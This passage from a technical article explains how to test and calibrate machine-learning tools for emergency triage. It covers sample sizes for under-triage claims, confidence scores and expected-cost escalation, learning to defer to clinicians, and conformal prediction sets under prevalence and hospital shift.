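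Other testers count every change of level, whether or not it does harm. In one set of results in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), stating that the patient spoke English changed the level in 6.3% of cases, and stating that the patient needed an interpreter or spoke another language changed it in 5.4%. In a second set, the figures were 19.0% and 25.9%. Mentioning English in that set mostly made the level less urgent, while mentioning another language or an interpreter mostly made it more urgent. This doesn't contradict the Dallas result, which concerned harmful changes that were consistent across models. But it suggests that the configuration behind the second set is unstable, because a patient's ability to speak English should rarely affect how soon they need a doctor.

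### How many patients a test needs

A clean result on a small group proves very little. If the true rate of serious under-triage is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test on 300 patients with no failures is just enough to support a claim that the tool misses no more than 1% of patients. With one failure, the same claim requires about 475 patients, and with two, it requires about 630.

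The patients counted have to be ones who could suffer the error in question. If level 1, the most urgent level, makes up 1% of visits, finding 300 such patients takes about 30,000 visits. The total number of visits needed rises quickly if the designers want the same assurance for a smaller group, assuming level 1 is equally common in every group.

| Patients to test | Share of all visits | Visits needed to find 300 |
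|---|---|---|
| All patients at level 1 | 1% | 30,000 |
| Level 1 patients in a group that makes up 10% of visits | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| Level 1 patients in a group that makes up 2% of visits | 0.02% | 1,500,000 |

Real studies fall well short of this. The Korean test set had 14,832 visits but only 251 patients at level 1. Four serious misses among those 251 gave a rate of 1.59%, with a published interval of 0.36% to 3.25%. The method used above gives a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.6%. So a large study of children's triage could not rule out a rate more than three times the 1% target, even before dividing the children by age or complaint. In Lille, 4 of the 657 patients were at the top level, and only one was in the validation set. A correct answer for that one patient leaves an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate.

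Showing that a tool is failing takes far fewer patients than showing that it triages well enough. Heerschap and colleagues studied 551 acute neurological cases and found that 26.3% were under-triaged, with a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. No plausible standard would accept that rate, so the tool does not triage this group well enough, and more data from the same population would not change that conclusion.

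Testers can save effort by collecting level 1 patients from several hospitals and years, without running the tool on everyone else. But if they collect the patients whom nurses put at level 1, they leave out the urgent patients whom nurses missed, and the test again depends on the nurse's level. It is safer to collect every patient whom the nurse or the tool rated urgent, add those with a bad outcome and a random sample of the rest, and have blinded experts assign the reference level.

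### Drawing the boundary

For each group $g$, let $n_g$ be the number of test patients whose reference level is urgent, $x_g$ the number the tool seriously under-triaged, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerable error. The group is inside the boundary only if the upper 95% limit $U$ is within that error:

$$U(x_g, n_g) \le \varepsilon$$

A group with too few patients fails automatically, because the upper limit on its under-triage rate is high even when the tool made no mistakes. Over-triage also needs a limit, because a tool that assigned level 2 to every patient with back pain would pass the first test but be useless.

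Testing more patient groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass even though the tool's error in that group is above the limit. If the tool's true error is just above the limit in each of 20 separate groups, each group has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The designers can reduce this risk by setting a stricter limit when they test many groups, or by using new patients to retest the groups that passed.

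The boundary must be defined by things the tool can check at arrival. The list of exclusions cannot include "patients at level 1", however badly the tool does on them, because the tool would have to triage them correctly to identify them. The designers need a substitute, such as a set of complaints and abnormal vital signs that captures most of these patients. Many patients also belong to several groups. An 85-year-old with a headache who needs an interpreter should go to a clinician if any of those three groups is outside the boundary. Even if the tool does well enough on each group separately, the test may have included no patient who belonged to all three.

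Escalating patients by group is also imprecise. The better of the two versions that Heerschap and colleagues tested under-triaged just over a quarter of the acute neurological cases, and a department that escalates the whole group loses any correct recommendations among the rest. To keep some of those, the tool needs a way to distinguish between neurological patients.

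## Estimating the chance that a recommendation is wrong

Two patients arrive with a headache. One is 25, has had migraines for years and has normal vital signs. The other is 58, has never had a headache like this one, and has no blood pressure on record. A boundary based on the complaint would group them together, but a confidence score can separate them because the tool calculates the score from each patient's own record.

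### Scores for a single patient

The simplest score is the probability the model gives to its most likely triage level, known as the highest class probability. If the model puts 94% on level 2, the score is 0.94. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of models that can abstain, describes this score as widely used. The score needs no extra modelling, and in a well-calibrated tool it equals the chance that the recommendation is right.

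Another option is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the triage levels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 for one patient, and 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 for another. The gap is 0.01 for the first patient and 0.25 for the second, but both recommendations have a 55% chance of being wrong. The gap is therefore good for finding near-ties but a poor measure of error on its own.

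Measuring ensemble disagreement takes more computing, because the designers train several copies of the model from different random starting points and compare their outputs for the same patient. If three of five copies give level 2 and the other two give level 3, the level depends partly on the starting point, and the case is a good candidate for escalation. But all the copies learn from the same records, so if those records rarely contain a certain kind of emergency, all five may give the same wrong level.

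None of these scores accounts for how harmful an error would be. Suppose the model puts 55% on level 3 for two patients. It puts 40% on level 4 and 5% on level 2 for the first patient, and 40% on level 2 and 5% on level 4 for the second. The highest probability and the gap are the same for both, but recommending level 3 is much more dangerous for the second patient.

### The expected cost of an error

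To include harm, the designers give each kind of error a cost. Let $y$ be the reference level, $k$ the recommended level and $p_y$ the model's probability for level $y$. Suppose under-triage costs 3 for each level of error and over-triage costs 1. The expected cost of recommending level $k$ is then

$$C(k) = \sum_{y<k} 3\,(k-y)\,p_y \;+\; \sum_{y>k} (y-k)\,p_y$$

Take a patient with probabilities of 0.30 for level 2, 0.55 for level 3 and 0.15 for level 4.

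| Recommended level | Cost if level 2 is right | Cost if level 3 is right | Cost if level 4 is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.80 + 1.65 = 3.45 |

Level 3 is the most likely level, but recommending level 2 has the lowest expected loss. With these losses, the best recommendation is the first level at which the probabilities, added up from level 1, reach a quarter. Here the total reaches 0.30 at level 2. The threshold is a quarter because the losses are in a 3-to-1 ratio, which gives 1/(1+3).

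The tool should escalate the patient only if a clinician would do better, so the rule compares the cheapest recommendation with the cost of human triage:

$$\text{escalate if} \quad \min_k C(k) > C_{\text{human}} + h$$

$C_{\text{human}}$ is the expected cost of the clinician's errors on such patients, and $h$ is the cost of handling the case, including the clinician's time and any delay. Suppose clinicians under-triage 10% of similar patients by one level and over-triage 25% by one level. Then $C_{\text{human}}$ is 0.10 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. If $h$ is 0.10, the total is 0.65, which is less than 0.85, so the tool should escalate. On a crowded night, $h$ might be 0.40. The total would then be 0.95, so the tool should recommend level 2.

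Computer scientists use much the same formula. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. If the 0.30 should have been 0.10, the expected cost of level 3 is much lower, and the tool may be escalating a case it could have answered. The rule also assumes that staff accept the tool's recommended level. If nurses catch some of its errors, the expected cost of an answered case is lower than $C(k)$. Clinicians should set the costs of 3 and 1, because these are judgements about harm that no dataset contains.

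An expected triage level is different from an expected cost. *Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE* (Samadian, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds past patients with similar vital signs and complaints and averages their triage levels. For the patient above, the average would be 0.30 × 2 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.85, which rounds to level 3. Averaging hides differences among the similar patients' levels. If half were at level 2 and half at level 4, the tool would give level 3, even though none of them had that level.

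The average still helps predict a level. When Samadian and colleagues added it to a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the rounded average alone reached 69.0%. They used only 2,501 of the more than 420,000 encounters in their database, partly because many diagnosis entries were too messy to use, so the sample may contain easier patients than a real department sees. They describe no option to escalate, but the spread of levels among the similar patients would be an obvious score to try.

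### Learning when the clinician will be right

$C_{\text{human}}$ is the hardest quantity in the rule to estimate because it differs from patient to patient. A designer could use one average for everyone, so that every case the model passes on carries the same fixed penalty. Computer scientists call this rejection learning. In learning to defer, designers also model when the human will be right.

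Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), with an example from skin cancer. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a rejection rule passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues also proved that the two methods have equivalent objectives when the human's expected loss is the same on every case. That condition hardly holds for triage nurses, who do better with some patients than others.

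Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every error costs the same. The tool should defer if

$$\max_y \; P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $Y$ is the reference level and $M$ is the level the clinician would choose. In words, the tool defers if the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the tool's best guess. The clinician may have information that the tool lacks, such as the patient's colour, but the tool only needs enough past cases to learn which records belong to patients whom clinicians triage well.

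One way to apply the rule is to train two separate models, one to predict the right triage level and one to predict whether the clinician will get it right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained a single model with "defer" as an extra category. If the model has limited capacity, training can then devote more of it to the cases where the human is weak. In a test on everyday images with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training examples, the single model and its expert together reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two-model method. However, a triage tool trained this way may be poor at the cases it usually hands over, which would make it a bad substitute when no clinician is free.

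Collecting the data is harder than building the model. For each past patient, the designers need the record as it stood at triage, the reference level, and the level a clinician chose without seeing the tool's output. The nurse's recorded level can serve as the clinician's choice, but the reference level must then come from another source, such as blinded expert review. Otherwise the clinician would never appear to be wrong, and under the rule above the tool would defer every patient.

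The clinicians in the data should also resemble those who will receive the escalated patients. Nurses' past decisions are a poor guide to how well a senior doctor would do. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes, but the pooled estimate may be wrong for the clinician on shift. More recent papers, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), deal with experts who vary.

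A department could have experts review only some of its records and use a model's predictions for the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried something similar with 5,000 images that had answers from a simulated human and 50,000 that did not. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the human would be wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. With this method, the human and model together were 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for two separately trained models and about 95.2% for the human alone. But the method sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for the two-model method. In an emergency department, 1.2 more points of accuracy might not justify more than twice as many escalations.

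Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the model or the expert alone. In a test on offensive-language detection, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.449 when the two-model method decided who handled each tweet. A triage tool could therefore widen the gap between groups even if it passes doubtful cases to nurses who are equally accurate on all of them, so testers should measure under-triage by group for the tool and clinicians together.

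Most of this evidence comes from experiments on images and text, usually with simulated human decision-makers. Madras and colleagues simulated theirs because real decision data were hard to obtain. The theory is sound, but these experiments do not show that a model can predict which emergency patients a nurse will triage correctly.

### Risk–coverage curves

Testers compare confidence scores using a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered cases against the answer rate, called coverage in machine learning. They run the tool on patients with known reference levels, sort the patients by confidence score, and calculate the error rate for all of them, then for the 90% with the highest scores, the top 80% and so on.

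If a tool is wrong on 25% of patients, a perfect score would rank all the errors at the bottom, and the error rate would reach zero at an answer rate of 75%. A useless score would leave the error rate at 25% at every answer rate. A harmful score would escalate the patients the tool gets right, so the error rate would rise as the tool answered fewer patients. The vertical axis can show all wrong triage levels, under-triage alone, or errors weighted by severity. This choice matters because a score that is good at finding over-triage may be bad at finding under-triage.

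Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy among answered cases if, and only if, no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. As Doku acknowledges, this is close to a restatement of what a good score is, but designers can easily test for it by dividing patients whose data were not used in training into bands by score and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next higher one.

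Doku ran this check on a model that sorted 10,000 hospital encounters into care pathways, which is a different task from emergency triage. Accuracy rose from 23.1% in the lowest of five score bands to 93.9% in the highest, and never fell from one band to the next. But the model was still too weak to be useful, because it had to leave 92% of encounters to people to reach 86% accuracy on the rest.

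The same paper gives some evidence for ensembles. A model trained on early film ratings predicted later ones, made after tastes had changed. Dropping the 25% of predictions with the least past data behind them raised the average error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.035. Dropping the 25% on which five copies of the model disagreed most lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Predicting film ratings is very different from triage, but the result is a reason for caution about scores that only count how much data the tool has seen.

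### CRS-Triage

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a confidence score built specifically for emergency triage. One branch of its model processes structured data, mainly vital signs, along with demographics and how the patient arrived. A separate branch processes the text of the chief complaint. The score depends on how reliable the two seem and whether they agree.

Each branch produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each of the five levels. The model adds 1 to each amount, then divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The uncertainty is 5 divided by that total. With no evidence, every level has a probability of 20% and the uncertainty is 1. With 15 units of evidence, the total is 20 and the uncertainty falls to 0.25.

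The model then uses the fields that staff have filled in to estimate how reliable the structured data are. It learns a weight for each field, and the reliability is the total weight of the filled-in fields divided by the total weight of all fields. Suppose oxygen saturation has a weight of 3, temperature a weight of 1 and the other fields a combined weight of 6. A record missing only oxygen saturation scores 0.7, and one missing only temperature scores 0.9. The score depends only on which values are present, so it doesn't change if a nurse types a heart rate of 15 instead of 150.

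For the text, the model combines the length of the complaint, how strongly the text points to one level, and the amount of evidence the text branch found. It learns how much weight to give each. It then measures the disagreement between the two branches with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare sets of probabilities, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A patient with the complaint "medication refill" and a heart rate of 140 should get a high value.

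These quantities determine how much of each branch's evidence goes into the final prediction. The two weights don't have to add up to 1, so the model can discount both branches when both look unreliable. The confidence score combines the two reliabilities, the certainty of each branch and of the combined prediction, the agreement between branches, and the gap between the top two levels. The tool escalates the patient if the score is below the cut-off.

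During training, the model pays a penalty for each level of error, and the penalty for under-triage is three times that for over-triage. Part of the training also aims at the confidence score $s_i$ itself. If $C_i$ is the expected penalty for patient $i$, the model tries to reduce

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\, C_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The training loss increases when the model assigns high confidence to a patient with a high expected penalty, so the model learns to lower its confidence on patients for whom an error would be serious. Training adds another penalty if average confidence falls below a target, since the model might otherwise give nearly every patient a low score.

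#### Results

Qiang and colleagues used 418,100 adult visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency part of the MIMIC-IV database, and a second emergency dataset called MC-MED. They split the patients in each dataset into training, validation and test sets. The MC-MED results therefore show that the method works on other data, but not that a model trained in one hospital works in another.

When the tool made a recommendation for every patient, it under-triaged 9.6% in MIMIC-IV-ED and 11.2% in MC-MED. When it escalated the 20% with the lowest scores, it under-triaged 4.7% and 5.3% of the remaining patients. For every 100 MIMIC-IV-ED patients, that reduces the number the tool under-triages from about 9.6 to about 3.8, so escalating a fifth of patients catches about 60% of the under-triage. The other 40% is among the patients who aren't escalated, for whom staff see a recommendation with no warning.

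The score's AUC for detecting errors was 0.812 in MIMIC-IV-ED and 0.791 in MC-MED. This means that a wrong recommendation had a higher score than a right one in about one in five such pairs.

Qiang and colleagues compared several scores on the same set of predictions. When the software answered 80% of cases in MIMIC-IV-ED, the average penalty was 0.315 when they ranked patients by highest probability, 0.239 by expected cost and 0.208 by the CRS score. Expected cost alone achieved about 70% of the CRS score's improvement over highest probability, and the proportion was similar in MC-MED. A designer with decent probabilities can calculate expected cost in a few lines of code, so it makes sense to try that before the more complex CRS score.

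The average penalty also falls by less with each further tenth of patients escalated. It was 0.406 when the tool answered everyone, 0.291 when it answered 90% and 0.208 when it answered 80%. These averages imply a penalty of about 1.44 per patient in the first tenth escalated and about 0.96 in the next. A department deciding whether to escalate another tenth should compare the clinicians' cost with the penalty in that tenth. The average over everyone still answered is lower and would make escalation look less worthwhile than it is.

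The researchers also removed parts of the model to see which mattered. The table shows how these removals changed MIMIC-IV-ED under-triage when the tool answers for every patient and the average penalty when it answers for 80% of patients.

| Change to the model | Under-triage, percentage points | Average penalty at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No reliability estimates | +1.5 | +0.041 |
| No disagreement measure | +0.3 | +0.023 |
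| Confidence training ignores the cost of errors | +0.8 | +0.050 |
| Equal penalties for under- and over-triage | +3.4 | +0.044 |

The costs matter at least as much as the reliability estimates. Disagreement adds less, although it did help detect when the researchers replaced patients' complaints with those of patients at other levels, with an AUC of 0.823 in MIMIC-IV-ED and 0.801 in MC-MED. When they deleted half the structured fields, the reliability of the structured data fell, but this was bound to happen because the formula counts the fields that are present.

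The ratio of the two penalties changes the balance of errors.

| Under-triage penalty relative to over-triage | MIMIC-IV-ED under-triage | MIMIC-IV-ED over-triage | MC-MED under-triage | MC-MED over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

Avoiding one case of under-triage adds less than one case of over-triage up to a training ratio of 3, and about two between 3 and 5. Qiang and colleagues chose 3 as a practical compromise. But a department that considers under-triage three times as bad as over-triage should accept two extra cases of over-triage to avoid one of under-triage, so by this simple count it would do slightly better with the model trained at 5. Departments can therefore tune the training ratio, which needn't equal how many times worse they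 consider under-triage.

The study is retrospective and involved no clinicians. Its reference triage levels come from hospital records, so the results show that the score finds patients on whom the model and the record disagree, but not that clinicians would triage those patients correctly.

### When confident errors fall on the sickest patients

A score can look good on average and still fail for one kind of patient. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The best of the standard models, MedFuse, combined hospital records with chest X-rays. Its average AUC was 0.739 when it made predictions for every patient. Having it abstain on its most uncertain cases should have raised the AUC, but the AUC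 fell to 0.705, averaged over a range of cut-offs.

The researchers attribute the problem to calibration that differs between patients who have a condition and those who don't. MedFuse's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only about 2 percentage points over all patients, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition and about 9 among those who didn't. The conditions with the largest calibration errors among affected patients also tended to gain least from abstention.

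The 49 points overstate the problem. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 5% chance of it. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it is off by 95 points among the patients who have the condition. Any measure restricted to people who turned out to have a rare condition will look bad for the same reason. Some of the fall in AUC may also be a side effect of abstention, which can leave very few patients with the condition among the answered cases. The study covers only one intensive-care dataset, as Lechuga López and colleagues point out, so it gives a reason to check a triage tool but doesn't prove that one will fail.

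The danger is still real, and a simple example shows how it could arise in triage. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 belong at level 2 and 900 at level 3. The tool gives the wrong level to 40 of the level 2 patients and 60 of the level 3 patients, an error rate of 10%. It gives high confidence scores to most of the level 2 patients it misclassifies, because they resemble the many level 3 patients in its training data. The department escalates the 200 patients with the lowest confidence scores.

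| | All 1,000 patients | The 200 escalated | The 800 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Urgent patients the tool under-triages | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Other patients | 900 | 160 | 740 |
| Other patients the tool over-triages | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 30% | 5% |

Escalation has halved the overall error rate among answered cases, but the tool now under-triages 30 of the 60 urgent patients it answers, or 50%, compared with 40% before. A risk–coverage curve based on the overall error rate would look excellent and would not show this dangerous increase. Fewer urgent patients get a wrong recommendation in total, but the errors that escalation removed were mostly over-triage. Qiang and colleagues report under-triage as a share of all answered patients, which cannot rule out the same pattern in their tool.

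The usual fixes have limited effect. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, left MedFuse's AUC under abstention at 0.705, as expected, because for a yes-or-no prediction it doesn't change which patients the model is most confident about. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.764, but across the three combined models that Lechuga López and colleagues tested, the gains were small on average and rarely statistically significant.

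Testers should therefore draw a separate curve for patients whose reference level is 1 or 2, showing the share that the tool under-triages at each answer rate. If that share rises as the tool answers fewer patients, a stricter cut-off will not solve the problem. The designers need a different confidence score, or a fixed rule that escalates patients with certain complaints or vital signs whatever their score.

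## Limiting errors with prediction sets and rejecting unfamiliar patients

A confidence score ranks patients, but designers must still choose the score below which the tool escalates. Conformal prediction calculates this cut-off from the tool's results on past patients, to keep errors within a limit the designers choose. It gives each new patient a prediction set, a list of triage levels designed to contain the reference level at a chosen frequency. If the set contains only one level, the tool recommends it. Otherwise, the tool escalates the patient. The method assumes that new patients resemble past ones, so the tool also needs a way to reject patients who don't.

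### Split conformal prediction step by step

The usual version is split conformal prediction. It works, without retraining, with any model that outputs a probability for each triage level.

The designers first set aside some patients whose reference levels are known and whose data was not used in training. Suppose there are 999 of these calibration cases. The score for each case is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the reference level, so a higher score means a worse prediction. If the reference level is 2 and the model assigned level 2 a probability of 70%, the score is 0.30. If the model assigned it only 5%, the score is 0.95.

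They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose one as the cut-off. With $n$ calibration cases and an error limit of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a 10% limit, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.9, or 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.75. A new patient's set then contains every level that would score 0.75 or less, which means every level with a probability of at least 0.25.

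The patient from the expected-cost example had probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15.

| Level | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |

The set is {2, 3}, so the tool escalates the patient.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off and the set contains the reference level, which gives the 90%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the patients is equally likely.

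This argument holds even for a poor model. A model that gives every level 20% for every patient would score 0.80 on every calibration case, and every set would contain all five levels. Coverage would be perfect, but the tool would escalate every patient. A set can also be empty. If a patient's probabilities are 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, no level reaches the 0.25 cut-off above, and the tool should escalate that patient too.

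### What the 10% limit covers

The guarantee applies to set coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the reference level, averaged over all patients and over the calibration samples the designers might have drawn. With 999 calibration cases, the true coverage of a particular tool will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

An average over all patients gives little protection to a rare level. If 10 patients in 1,000 belong at level 1, the tool can leave level 1 out of all ten sets and use up only one percentage point of its ten-point allowance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the general formula. If a share $\pi$ of patients has the outcome in question, the guarantee implies only that

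$$\text{coverage for those patients} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. At a 10% limit, a level that makes up 20% of patients has a floor of 50%, and one that makes up 1% has no floor at all.

Real models can come close to this worst case. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted death in hospital from data recorded on the first day of intensive care. They used 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals, and fewer than 11% of the patients died. With XGBoost, 89.5% of the sets contained the true outcome, almost exactly the target, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a set that included death.

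A buyer who sees only the usual summary figures, AUC and overall coverage, could not detect this. When You and colleagues multiplied or divided every patient's predicted odds of death by 4, the ranking of patients stayed the same, so the AUC did too. After recalibration, overall coverage was still between 89.4% and 89.6%, but coverage of the patients who died was 59.3% with the higher odds and 2.4% with the lower.

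The limit also does not apply to the answered cases alone. Suppose the tool gives 500 of 1,000 patients a single level and the other 500 a larger set, and every larger set contains the reference level. The 100 errors the limit allows can then all fall on the single-level patients, for an error rate of 20%. In general, the error rate among answered cases can reach the error limit divided by the answer rate. A stricter limit, say 5%, would make the sets larger and lower the answer rate, so the worst case might improve little.

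### Calibrating each level separately

One remedy for rare levels is to calculate each level's cut-off from only the calibration cases at that level. At least 90% of patients whose reference level is 2 will then have level 2 in their set, and the same holds for every other level.

Suppose level 2 calibration cases often got a low probability for level 2, so the separate cut-offs are 0.08 for level 2, 0.30 for level 3 and 0.20 for level 4. The prediction set includes each level whose probability is at least its cut-off. A patient with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for levels 2, 3 and 4 gets the set {2, 3}. With a single cut-off of 0.25 for all levels, the set would have been {3}, and the nurse would have seen a confident recommendation of level 3.

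Ensuring coverage for each triage level means escalating more patients. When You and colleagues calibrated by outcome and predicted risk together, the share of patients who died whose prediction set included death rose from 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients had both death and survival in their set. At a single Boston hospital, the figures were 90.6% and 61.1%. These predictions were about intensive care, where survival may be harder to predict than the difference between level 2 and level 4, so a triage tool might do better. Still, a vendor that advertises per-level coverage should have to state the corresponding answer rate.

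Separate cut-offs also need enough patients at each level. With 8 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the cut-off would be the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which doesn't exist, so by convention that level is kept in every set. If the level is 1, the tool can never recommend a less urgent level for anyone. Li and colleagues give the general condition, which works out to at least 9 cases for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

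Those 99 patients are enough to calculate a cut-off but too few to show that it is safe. The cut-off is the worst score among the 99, and there is about a 5% chance that the tool's true miss rate is above 3%. It takes about 300 patients to have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, as it does in a test with no misses.

### Limiting errors among the answered cases

StratCP limits the overall error rate among the patients for whom a tool gives an answer. *Act or Defer* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes the method for models that read medical images. The user sets a limit on the error rate among selected patients, such as 5%, and StratCP looks for patients it can select within that limit.

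A simplified version of the calculation compares confidence cut-offs on 1,000 labelled past cases. At one cut-off, the tool would answer 500 cases and get 24 of them wrong, which is 4.8% and within the error limit. At a lower cut-off, it would answer 600 and get 36 wrong, which is 6% and too many. The full method uses conformal p-values, which measure how often the tool was wrong on past cases while at least as confident as it is about the current one, and corrects for sample size.

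StratCP then builds prediction sets for the deferred patients. Their cases are harder than average, so it calibrates their sets only on past cases that the same rule would have deferred. A triage tool that escalates patients without assigning them a triage level can skip this step.

StratCP did better than standard conformal prediction in the group's tests. One task was to predict whether a brain tumour has a mutation in the IDH gene, with an error limit of 5%. Of the positive calls StratCP selected, 4.6% were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method. In diagnosing 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients, an average of 119.2 compared with 97.5.

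StratCP selects from a group of patients considered together, but emergency patients arrive one at a time, so a department would have to fix the cut-off in advance from past visits. The error budget also limits the share of recommendations that are wrong, not the share of urgent patients missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients belong at level 1 or 2, and the tool recommends a less urgent level for 600 patients. A 5% budget allows 30 of those recommendations to be wrong. If all 30 are for urgent patients, the tool has under-triaged 30% of the urgent patients while staying within its budget. Designers therefore need an error limit for each urgent level as well as one for all the cases the tool answers.

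### "Don't know" answers at emergency triage

In the largest test at emergency triage, the model predicts disposition, meaning where the patient goes after the emergency department, rather than urgency. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used 560,486 adult visits to one academic and two community hospitals between 2014 and 2017. They trained an XGBoost model, added a "Don't know" output for uncertain cases, and tested the model on a random sample of 56,000 visits.

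| Setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, answers everyone | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% confidence | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% confidence | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Moving from the standard model to the 90% setting cuts missed cases from 28% to 12% of the patients the model should have picked out. This assumes that Abdulai and colleagues counted only answered cases, which seems likely. Part of the improvement comes simply from excluding the patients the model found hardest. Clinicians then have to judge about a third of patients without the model's help, and each department would need to work out separately whether it has the staff for that.

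The confidence settings are apparently not error limits of the kind described above. If the 60% setting were a 40% error limit, standard conformal sets would be wrong or empty for about 40% of patients, but wrong answers and "Don't know" together come to less than 30%. A buyer told that a tool runs "at 90% confidence" should ask what the 90% refers to.

Disposition, like other outcomes, is a poor proxy for triage level. The test sample also came from the same hospitals and years as the training data, which is the easiest setting for a conformal method.

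### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument fails when the new patient comes from a different population, most obviously at a new hospital. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a classifier with a separate cut-off for each diagnosis and a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 90.4% on images from the original source but 84.2% on a collection taken with other devices. The share of cases the tool accepted also fell, from 32.4% to 11.5%, yet its accuracy on the accepted cases dropped from 97.9% to 93.0%.

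Other tools show no such caution. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods on pancreatic cancer samples from a different group of patients. Their target coverage was 95%, but they reached only 78.0% to 85.3%, even though one of them included a correction for the difference between the groups. The sets nearly always contained a single subtype, so the answers would have looked confident to a user. A tool may therefore fail at a new hospital without a jump in its escalation rate, although a jump is still a useful warning.

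OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of a sepsis triage method by Kwon and Kim, reports smaller drops in coverage on data unlike the training data. Coverage fell by 2.7 percentage points, or by 1.8 when the method gave more weight to the most relevant calibration cases. These figures are second-hand, from a marketing page, and need to be checked against the original paper before anyone bases a decision on them.

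The straightforward fix is to recalibrate on several hundred local patients before deployment. Recalibration requires a reference triage level for each patient, preferably based on more than the nurse's assignment.

#### Missing measurements

Hospitals also differ in what they record, and patients with complete records may differ from those without. In a conference abstract of the intensive-care study, You, Ou and Shi report that standard conformal prediction covered 90% of patients overall but only 82% of a subgroup with few missing measurements. Staff tend to order more tests for sicker patients, who are harder to predict, and this may explain the lower coverage.

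To correct this, they find the measurement whose availability varies most between hospitals, then calibrate separately for patients with and without it. In the full study, this reduced the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% by a median of 1.9 percentage points across six combinations of dataset and model. Calibrating separately for three groups of patients, divided by predicted risk, worked better across a wide range of other measurements. With XGBoost on the multi-hospital data, the largest deviation in any group was 2.0 points after calibration by risk and 11.6 points after calibration by missing data.

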